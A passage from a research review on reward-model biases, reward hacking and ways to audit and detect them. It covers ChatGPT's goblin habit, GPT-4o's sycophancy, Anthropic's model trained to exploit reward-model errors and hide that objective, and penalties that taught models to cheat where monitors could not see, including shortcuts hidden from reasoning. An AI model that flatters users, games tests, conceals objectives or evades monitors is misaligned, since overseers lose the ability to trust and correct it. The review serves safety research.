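The ideal figures would be 0% and 100%. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Skywork-V2-8B, the benchmark leader, abandoned a correct answer 31% of the time. It also did so 11% of the time when the user agreed with the correct answer, so flattery isn't the only problem.

To estimate how closely an answer resembled a language model's style, Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable the answer was under that model than under nine others. The correlation between this measure and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the style of at least one language model. A correlation of that size would account for 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranked answers.

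### Removing a bias from the activations

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove biases without retraining. They collected the reward model's final activations, h, for answers with a feature and for matching answers without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. The repair subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it:

h_new = h − α(p · h)p

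The number α sets the strength of the repair, and α = 1 removes the direction completely. Suppose a short answer has activations (2, 1), a long version has (2.6, 1.8), and each answer's reward is the sum of its two activations, so the scores are 3 and 4.4. The activations differ by p = (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction turns both sets of activations into (0.8, −0.6), so both answers score 0.2.

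Real biases don't align as neatly, but the repair reduced the length and overconfidence biases in all five models and the order bias in three. The average RewardBench 2 score fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, after the researchers removed all three biases together. They also had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to new maths problems. The size of the average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

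Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues labelled answers with low, medium or high confidence and measured the correlation between the label each reward model favoured and whether the model had picked the right answer. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Qwen-based Skywork model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-V2-8B. At half strength, the removal left Skywork-V2-8B at 0.35. Developers therefore have to tune the removal for each reward model.

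Fein and colleagues couldn't fix sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other problems. The score is a weighted sum of the final activations, so removing a direction changes the weights by a fixed amount, which can't penalise agreement only when the user is wrong. Fein and colleagues put sensitivity to style in the same category as sycophancy, because style is mixed up with content in ways that vary from prompt to prompt.

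They did not train policies on the repaired reward models. Lamparth and colleagues showed that removing one bias can push a policy towards another, and a fixed benchmark can't rule this out.

### What a clean audit leaves open

An audit with matched answers can establish that a particular feature raises the score on a particular kind of prompt, but not that no other biases exist. Wang and colleagues found no candidates on 13 of their 20 topics, but think they probably missed some biases. Scoring the whole vocabulary covers every one-token answer, but only to the chosen questions. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 16 billion two-token answers.

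Some biases that audits find may never affect a policy. For example, if a policy never writes triple spaces, training can't reward them. But developers can't easily predict which features a policy's outputs will have during a long training run.

A policy can also acquire an unwanted habit from a reward model that has no preference for it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes tests for a bias towards the keyword "AI". For 1,000 prompts, the researchers compared similar answers with and without the keyword. Their own reward model scored the version with the keyword higher 77% of the time. Four outside reward models, including one from Skywork, more often favoured the version without it, so they passed the audit.

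The researchers then used the outside reward models to choose among answers from a policy whose better answers tended to contain the keyword "AI". All four gave higher average scores to answers with the keyword, because those answers were better in other ways. Selecting for quality would therefore have made the keyword more common. An audit of the reward model alone could not have revealed this, because the link between quality and the keyword was in the policy's answers.

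## Tracing odd behaviour back to the reward that caused it

Some faults in a reward show up only in the finished model's behaviour, so investigators have to work backwards from an odd habit to whatever rewarded it in training. OpenAI has published two such investigations, one into a chatbot that kept mentioning goblins and one into a chatbot that flattered its users. Anthropic deliberately planted a fault like this to check whether investigators would find the right cause.

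### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI did not find the increase especially alarming at the time.

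With GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and OpenAI looked at which conversations the goblins came from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be a playful and unapologetically nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The ratio of mentions per response, compared with all other responses, was therefore:

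(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

If the model had simply picked up an internet fashion, the goblins should have been spread more evenly.

The request for playful language explained some of this. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets, whereas a signal unaffected by them would do so in roughly half.

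### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked answers with and without the instructions during training and found that goblin mentions rose by nearly the same factor in both. Most mentions could still come from Nerdy conversations. A tenfold rise, for example, could take mentions from 1% to 10% of Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.1% of the others.

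OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, and some of those mentioned goblins, so the model wrote about goblins more often. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as fine-tuning examples, which strengthened the habit. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

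In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recreated the habit of mentioning goblins in small open models to study when it spreads. They fine-tuned each model to mention goblins under one system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), then tested it under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", a Llama model with 8 billion parameters mentioned goblins in 60% of answers under that prompt and 51% under the others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where goblins appeared 62 percentage points more often than under the others.

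The second result alone suggests that a habit learned under the Nerdy instructions should have stayed mostly confined to them, but earlier training can weaken that confinement. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins without any system prompt, then continued training it under a more distinctive prompt, the average gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. OpenAI's recycled fine-tuning examples may have had a similar effect.

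Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy, a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour when there is no system prompt. In the Llama model trained as a helpful assistant, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 51% to 6%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed above 60%. They also tried it in reinforcement learning on coding problems with a grader that the model could cheat. The penalty reduced the share of answers in which the model cheated from between 42% and 55%, depending on the prompt, to at most 0.2%. With the penalty, accuracy under the training prompt rose from 38% to 44%, nearly as much as without it. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but accuracy reached only 41%.

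### Why GPT-5.5 inherited the goblins

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins, and it filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

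Employees noticed this as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it. The public found the instruction soon after the model's release. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), the instruction began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and made an exception for creatures that were clearly relevant. Such an instruction hides a habit without undoing the training behind it. OpenAI also published a command for running Codex without the instruction.

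The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the habit is strong but circumstantial. The reward gave higher scores to outputs containing the words, the words were concentrated where it applied, and mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt rose together. OpenAI does not report training a second copy of the model without that reward, which would have shown how much of the habit the reward caused.

### The GPT-4o update

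A year earlier, OpenAI had dealt with a more serious fault. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

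OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

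A simple calculation shows how changes can pass separately and fail together. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.8 higher. If ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the candid answer's lead is:

lead = 0.4 × (1 − w) − 0.8 × w

The candid answer leads by 0.16 at w = 0.2 and trails by 0.08 at w = 0.4. So two changes that each shifted a fifth of the weight towards what users like could look harmless when tested separately but reward flattery when combined. OpenAI has not published the actual weights and called its explanation an early assessment.

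### Why OpenAI released it

Before release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of ability and behaviour on the update, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users also tried the update and seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems.

The warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive numbers over these impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

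OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the following two days. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user trial goes well.

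Later research helps explain why that trial gave no warning. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews three experiments, published together in *Science*, with 2,405 participants in total. Advice that validated people's actions made them more certain they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they preferred and trusted the validating assistants more. Sycophancy can therefore appear as an improvement in a trial that measures what users like.

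### A model built to exploit its reward model

In both OpenAI cases, nobody outside the company can check whether it identified the full cause. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, described an exercise at Anthropic in which the organisers knew the answer. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when it knew that users wouldn't want it, and to conceal this. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the researchers built it as follows:

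1. Invent 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate or penalising advice to see a doctor.
2. Train the model on invented documents that present these errors as findings from an Oxford study.
3. Fine-tune it on answers that exploit 47 of the errors, then apply reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that really makes those 47 errors.
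4. Train it to resist questions designed to expose the objective. One of the 47 errors supported this, since it consisted of giving very low scores to answers that admit to being influenced by flaws in the reward.

A model could learn 47 odd habits this way without acquiring a general objective, so the researchers looked for behaviour that training had never rewarded. The model also began to exploit the five remaining errors, which it had learned about only from the documents.

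In another test, they gave the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models like blocks of computer code. When they asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put a needless code block in its answer. It followed preferences attributed to reward models more often than those attributed to groups such as mathematicians, so it was not just suggestible in general. Versions trained without the invented documents showed much less of this behaviour. The model's objective was a deliberately planted form of the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues later measured in o3.

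### Four teams look for the objective

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. To succeed, a team had to trace one odd habit, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, to the model's knowledge of reward-model errors, and list more than 90% of those errors. The table gives the time until a team discovered that knowledge.

| Team | Access | Result | Total researcher-hours |
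|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Succeeded | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Succeeded | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Succeeded | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Failed | More than 70 |

All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up about one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million text sequences they received. Team 1's only researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the sparse-autoencoder features that the sentence activated. One of these features was also active on the invented documents.

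Team 2 first listed strange behaviours in conversation, such as recommending a film at the end of an unrelated answer. It then traced the features active at those moments and eventually reached the same documents.

Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's answer, as though the model were privately planning what not to mention, and let it continue. Some of the hundreds of continuations mentioned reward models and the Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for in the data. But the team had found the documents slightly earlier by chance, because the language model that wrote them kept reusing the invented name Carlos Mendoza.

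Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, but without the training data it couldn't rule out that developers had taught the model each behaviour directly.

The exercise gives only limited support to interpretability tools. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search for text similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence, which didn't use the audited model, ranked one of the documents 20th. However, sparse autoencoders also worked where that search usually failed, for instance when the researchers started from an example of the behaviour instead of a description. The teams' times are weak evidence about which method is best, because there were only four teams and they differed in size. The documents also made the task easier than a real investigation, because real training data rarely contain an explicit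 account of what the reward gets wrong.

### The open replication

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a version built on Llama 3.3 70B so that other researchers could practise on it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They replaced reinforcement learning with the method of Rafailov and colleagues, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The model again exploited the five errors left out of this training. A version fine-tuned only on high-scoring answers did not generalise to them.

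The replication reveals its hidden objective less often than the original model. Anthropic's researchers sometimes extracted the objective from the original by having it write the user's side of a conversation, which worked in 1.2% of attempts, or continue a third-person text about "the assistant", which worked in 11.4%. After the replication was trained to resist such questioning, both rates were close to zero, as was the rate for an automated interrogator that had been given the objective.

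Sheshadri and colleagues found one sparse-autoencoder feature that was active when the model exploited many different errors and on the invented documents. The autoencoder was trained on the ordinary Llama model, so an auditor might not need to train a new one for each suspect model. But in the ordinary model, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects. No teams audited the replication, so it is unclear whether anyone would have recognised the feature as a clue.

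Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, got further by comparing the replication with the original Llama. Both models read ordinary web text, and at each position the method calculates, for every token v:

Δ(v) = score in the trained model − score in the original model

At each position, the method lists the tokens whose scores (the numbers that softmax turns into probabilities) rose most, typically 100 of them. It then counts how often each token appears across the lists. About 30,000 positions are enough. Variants of "AI" appeared most often, followed by tokens such as "Kotlin" (a programming language), "chocolate" and "atomic". Kocher and colleagues linked the leading tokens to at least a third of the 52 errors, but they already had the list of errors. An auditor would see only the tokens, and might not guess from "atomic" that the model adds atomic numbers to its answers.

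### Analysis: which automatic detector would have caught each case?

Apart from the *Diff Mining* test, nobody has reported running an automatic detector on these three cases. The last column of the table is therefore a judgement based on how such detectors work.

| Case | First sign | How investigators found the cause | Most promising detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | Complaints about tone, then word counts | Compared personalities, then reward scores | Word frequencies compared across model versions |
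| GPT-4o | Testers' unease, then users' complaints | Reviewed the changes in the update | A language model comparing old and new answers |
| Planted objective | Deliberate search | Found the invented documents | Token scores compared with the original model's |

A detector that judges one answer at a time would probably have missed the increase in goblin mentions, since a single mention is unremarkable. Word counts over many answers would have shown it clearly. Suppose "goblin" appeared in one answer in 10,000 before GPT-5.1 and 2.75 in 10,000 afterwards. A million answers from each period would contain about 100 and 275 mentions. The standard deviation of the difference is about √(100 + 275), or 19, so the increase of 175 would be about nine standard deviations, enough to stand out even if the detector tracked 100,000 different words.

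Sorting the results would be harder, because news events and new features also change which words a chatbot uses. Splitting the counts by personality would have helped, as it did for OpenAI. An automated search for reward-model biases might have found the preference before training, but only if some of the sampled answers contained creatures.

A good way to detect sycophancy is to give the old and new models the same prompts and have a language model describe how their answers differ. This is better than counting words, because a model can endorse a false belief without using any stock phrase. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that simple versions of this approach compete well with more elaborate ones. It would probably have worked on GPT-4o, where the change was broad. The comparing model should describe the differences without judging which answers are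 better, since a model trained on similar ratings might prefer the flattering ones. Even a clear alert might not have stopped the release, though, because OpenAI already had a warning from its testers and gave more weight to users' approval.

Many detectors that use the model's own ordinary behaviour as the trusted set would miss the planted objective. Marks and colleagues found that one feature linked to reward-model errors was active at the start of 96% of the model's answers to ordinary questions. A detector fitted to those answers would treat the feature as normal. The trusted set has to come from an earlier version of the model that doesn't have the same fault. Comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4, for example, would have revealed only the increase in goblins, not the habit they already shared.

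Researchers could test these judgements on AuditBench, a later collection of models with 14 planted quirks. According to *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), these include agreeing with users who are wrong and becoming steadily more cheerful during a conversation. The first quirk resembles the GPT-4o fault, and a detector would miss the second if it read only the first answer in each conversation.

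## Running anomaly detection on the reward signal

OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a faulty reward only after the habit had reached users. A detector that runs during training could alert the developer while the reward can still be changed. Researchers have tried comparing a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, and looking for unusual activations inside the reward model. Deciding how to respond to a detected anomaly is harder, because a policy can adapt to any detector that affects its reward.

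### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, proposed treating misaligned policies as anomalies. They trained agents on nine faulty rewards in four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and an Atari game. In one traffic task, the policy controls a car joining a highway. The true goal is short journeys, but the reward measures average speed. Small networks learned to merge, slightly slowing the other cars. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the many cars on the highway moving fast but left the stopped car's passengers stuck.

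Higher proxy rewards came with lower true rewards in five of the nine cases. In four of those, the true reward dropped suddenly as the networks grew, so the drop was hard to predict from the smaller networks.

In the detection task, the detector receives a trusted policy, which is a small or medium-sized one that people have found acceptable. It must then classify other policies as acceptable or problematic without seeing the true reward. The researchers ran each unknown policy and, at regular steps, compared the probabilities that the two policies gave to each action. One of their measures was the Hellinger distance:

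distance = ½ × Σ (√p − √q)²

Here p and q are the two policies' probabilities for an action, and the sum covers all actions. Suppose the trusted policy has a 10% probability of tightening COVID restrictions and a 90% probability of leaving them alone, while the unknown policy has a 90% probability of tightening them and a 10% probability of leaving them alone. The distance is then 0.4, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The anomaly score was either the mean distance over the run or the range (the largest distance minus the smallest). The table gives AUROCs.

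| Task and fault in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean distance | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| COVID-19, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 0.60 | 0.88 |

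Each detector had an AUROC below 0.6 on at least one task. The range may have done better on COVID-19 because a policy can match the trusted one on most days and differ sharply on a few. But the samples are tiny. The COVID-19 task has only 42 pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy, so each pair accounts for 2.4 percentage points of the AUROC. One of the researchers labelled the policies and left out the ambiguous ones, which made the task easier.

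Pan and colleagues suggested adding a detector to the training objective to remove unwanted behaviour. They warned that the policy would then optimise against the detector, so the detector would have to be robust to that optimisation.

### Outliers inside the reward model

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) look for anomalies in the reward model's internal representation of each answer. An ordinary reward model's activations contain a lot of information unrelated to people's preferences. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses the activations into a code of 128 or 256 numbers and calculates the reward from that code alone.

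For each number in the code, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, then draws a random value from that bell curve. Training rewards the model for predicting people's choices and charges it for the information in the code. The charge for each number is β times:

½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every answer carries no information and incurs no penalty. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 2.3β. The network therefore tends to keep a detail only if it improves the predictions by more than the penalty it adds.

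The detector then works as follows:

1. Collect answers that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning, and fit a Gaussian to their codes.
2. During reinforcement learning, measure the squared Mahalanobis distance of each new answer's code from the mean of those earlier codes.
3. Convert the distance into a p-value, and flag the answer if p is below 0.01.
4. Track the share of answers flagged as training proceeds.

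When each code has 128 numbers, ordinary answers have an average squared distance of 128, and the threshold is about 168. If the codes are Gaussian, the detector flags about 1% of ordinary answers, so the warning sign is a rising share of flagged answers, not a single flag. Miao and colleagues discard the most distant of the earlier answers so that the rest fit a Gaussian better, which could push the share of ordinary answers flagged somewhat above 1%.

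They tested the method on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. Across all the models and datasets, answers that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking lay far from answers written before reinforcement learning, while other answers written afterwards stayed close. When an ordinary reward model supplied the reward, the share of flagged answers started low and then rose sharply. Using this signal to decide when to stop a Llama 2 training run produced answers that GPT-4 judged better than those from training to the end or using a KL penalty.

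The distance can also serve as a penalty:

reward = reward model's score − γ × distance

The distance penalty permits new wording as long as the code stays ordinary, whereas a KL penalty discourages any change in the probabilities of words. In comparisons on Llama 2, with InfoRM as the reward model for both policies, GPT-4 rated the policy trained with the distance penalty better on 57% of helpfulness prompts and the KL-trained policy better on 13%. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 30% and 24%. The rest were ties.

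### When an outlier is not a hack

The link between outliers and hacks depends on the compression. When Miao and colleagues repeated the analysis with an ordinary reward model's activations, the outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacks. Even with InfoRM, plain distance and the angle between codes failed to separate hacks from other responses.

The tests also define a hack narrowly. GPT-4 checked answers only for severe repetition, needless refusal and straying from the question, all of which change an answer conspicuously. A fluent answer with invented details would not count as a hack, so the tests can't show whether it would be an outlier. If the policy already invented details before reinforcement learning, the trusted set would include such answers.

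In the other direction, reinforcement learning is supposed to change a policy's answers, and a much better answer may be unlike anything the policy wrote before. The researchers' own theory suggests a more modest reading of an outlier. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the code and that nobody knows the weights exactly. The lowest plausible reward for an answer is then:

estimated reward − constant × distance

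The distance here measures how uncertain the reward model's score is. Under this reading, a penalty on distance makes sense even when the policy has done nothing wrong, because the score is unreliable. The derivation also assumes that the answers people compared came from the same distribution as the policy's earlier answers. In the experiments, the comparisons came from Anthropic's public data and the policy had been fine-tuned on other conversations.

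### A hacker and an auditor

InfoRM's detector uses no labelled examples of reward hacking. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead train one model to produce hacks and another to recognise them.

The first model, the Hacker, learns to write answers that score highly on a frozen reward model while evading the second. The second, the Auditor, is a small network that reads the reward model's final activations and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. The two take turns improving. Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may really be good, so the researchers select its training examples by a suspicion score:

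suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G is the reward of the Hacker's answer minus that of the answer people preferred, divided by the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C is the cosine of the angle between two directions in the activations, one from the rejected answer to the preferred one and the other from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 3, and C is 0.2, then G is 1 and the suspicion is 0.8. In this example, the Hacker's answer gained reward by moving in a direction that people's choice doesn't support.

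The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on:

gated reward = reward model's score × A^γ

On a test set of high-scoring answers, the Auditor gave genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 and gave hacks an average of 0.21. With γ = 2, answers with those probabilities keep 79% and 4% of their reward. The multiplication works only if scores are positive, since it would raise a negative score, such as −2, towards zero, so a developer has to set the scale's zero point first.

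The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The InfoRM version here is an earlier one from 2024, without the distance penalty.

| Training | Gives in when user disagrees | Answer length (tokens) | Games visible code tests | Passes hidden code tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34% | 142 | 4% | 32% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 68% | 341 | 57% | 37% |
| With a KL penalty | 54% | 261 | 44% | 35% |
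| InfoRM | 44% | 206 | 36% | 36% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43% | 184 | 32% | 37% |
| Reward gated by the Auditor | 36% | 157 | 18% | 38% |

The reward model in the second-to-last row was repaired with the same hacks, so the Auditor evidently added something beyond the extra data. But the gated policy still gamed the tests nearly five times as often as the starting model.

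Beigi and colleagues report error rates for the Auditor that are hard to reconcile with the average AUROC of 0.82 they report elsewhere. At the chosen settings, the Auditor wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of genuine answers and missed 5% to 9% of hacks. Any detector with those rates must have an AUROC of at least 0.85. The figures presumably come from different test sets, which would mean that the Auditor's performance depends considerably on the cases it is tested on.

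The Auditor also transferred unevenly between kinds of hack. When it was trained on flattery and tested on excessive length, or the reverse, its AUROC was about 0.76. When it was trained on either of these and tested on code gaming, or the reverse, its AUROC was 0.55 to 0.62, not far above chance. The Auditor could therefore miss a hack that the Hacker never found. It could also miss one that moves in the same direction as people's preferences, such as a polished but wrong answer that most annotators choose.

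### What a penalty teaches

Once a detector flags an episode, the developer can discard it, penalise it, or stop training. Stopping when the share of flagged episodes rises is simple, but it gives up any further improvement. Discarding or penalising flagged episodes lets training continue, but hacks the detector misses still earn their full reward.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) describes the incentive to break rules where violations go unnoticed. Training can penalize a violation only if something detects it. Suppose one policy always follows a rule, and another follows it only where violations would be noticed. Both comply in every episode where a violation would be noticed, so neither is penalized. In the episodes that the monitor misses, the second policy can earn more reward by breaking the rule. Adding monitors catches more violations, but the incentive remains wherever violations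 would still go unnoticed.

A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose honest attempts earn 0.4 on average and two kinds of shortcut each earn 1. The monitor always catches the first kind and never the second. At the start, 90% of attempts are honest, 9% use the first shortcut and 1% use the second. Each batch multiplies a behaviour's weight by e^(0.1 × reward). The table shows the mix after 100 batches.

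| Response to a flag | Honest | Detectable shortcut | Undetectable shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| Discard the attempt | 18% | Under 0.1% | 82% |
| Subtract 1.5 from its reward | 18% | Under 0.1% | 82% |

The monitor detects almost no cheating, although four in five attempts still involve it. If the developer had done nothing, they would at least have seen the problem.

The result changes if the monitor misses half of all shortcuts at random. Each shortcut then earns 1 half the time and −0.5 the other half, for an average of 0.25, which is less than honest work earns. Penalties favour undetected cheating when the policy can learn which violations will escape detection, which helps explain why the random audits that Wang and colleagues tested worked fairly well. The penalty must also be large enough, because subtracting only 0.5 from every shortcut would leave a reward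 of 0.5, still more than honest work earns.

*hacktrace* (2026) describes this in training on programming tasks. When the penalty came from a detector that judged the finished code's text, 46% of the passing solutions late in training still cheated. With the study's own detector, which learned from how solutions behaved, the figure was 1.5%. The text detector's AUROC on the trained policy's solutions fell to between 0.13 and 0.18, meaning it usually ranked the remaining cheats as more honest than the honest solutions. Those figures are uncertain because most of the remaining cheating came from a few training runs. The study's own detector also needed a strong enough penalty. In a setting with conflicting tests, it ended the cheating at a penalty weight of 1, but at 0.5 about 95% of passing solutions still cheated.

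Some penalties might still work. A network trained on examples of noticed violations might learn the general rule, because the rule can be simpler to learn than the monitor's blind spots. Whether it does is an empirical question, and probably depends on how easy the blind spots are to learn and how much reward the network gets from exploiting them.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google ran into a version of this problem by mistake. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the run, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) is a shorter companion to that report. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results.

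During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

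If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent ones rose from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a 61% fall and concluded that cheating had more than halved, but much of that fall may therefore reflect shorter or vaguer mentions.

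Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Monitors such as OpenAI's rely mainly on that reasoning, so training against it can damage a detector that the developer will need after release. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model.

### Confining what the policy learns

A developer can also use flags without changing the reward. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) let the policy learn from flagged episodes, but only in a part of the network that they later remove. They call the method GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning).

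They freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons to every layer, a "retain" set and a "forget" set. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The policy attempts tasks with both sets switched on, and receives the usual flawed reward.
2. If the monitor flags an attempt, the training procedure updates only the forget set, at double strength.
3. If the monitor does not flag it, the procedure updates both sets.
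4. Alongside this, the policy practises separate "anchor" tasks with only the retain set switched on, so that this set also works alone. Ideally, these tasks offer no way to cheat.
5. After training, the developer deletes the forget set.

GRAFT also changes the comparison between attempts at the same problem. Suppose two flagged attempts earn 1 each, one honest attempt earns 1 and another earns 0. The ordinary average is 0.75, so the honest success beats it by 0.25. GRAFT leaves out the flagged attempts, which lowers the average to 0.5 and doubles the honest success's credit.

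In the main experiment, Qwen3 8B had to use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. It returned a solution and the test that checked it, and got full reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by making the test accept anything, by removing the rule about how often each number may appear, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor recognised only the first method.

Without intervention, the policy used the first method in most attempts. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, it stopped using that method but removed the rule in about 26% of attempts, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference. With GRAFT, the policy cheated in up to 38% of attempts while the forget set was present and almost never after its removal. In a version of the task where cheating was impossible, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.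 The routing helped reduce cheating, since the policy still cheated about 22% of the time when the researchers updated both sets on every attempt and then deleted one.

The researchers also trained a small model (135 million parameters) in six toy environments. In one, the model receives a reward of 1 for answering a simple question correctly and an extra 0.1 for each emphatic word. The monitor flags "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but not "indeed". When flagged attempts were penalised, the model learned to say that a banana is "indeed" yellow. Across the six environments, penalising or discarding flagged attempts left high rates of undetectable hacking, while GRAFT reduced both detectable and undetectable hacking. In these tests, GRAFT's anchor tasks did include a penalty for flagged attempts, so the policy had some exposure to the monitor.

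### Why GRAFT might work, and where it fails

Undetected hacks still update the retain set, so it isn't obvious why removing the forget set should eliminate them. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons. First, a policy that already gets full reward from detectable hacks has little to gain from finding other kinds. Second, if the forget set makes hacking likely in general, an undetected hack is unsurprising and causes only a small update. Third, the update may strengthen features already in the forget set instead of building new ones in the retain set. The first reason fits the arithmetic task, where the undetectable hacks never spread, but the evidence for the other two is weak.

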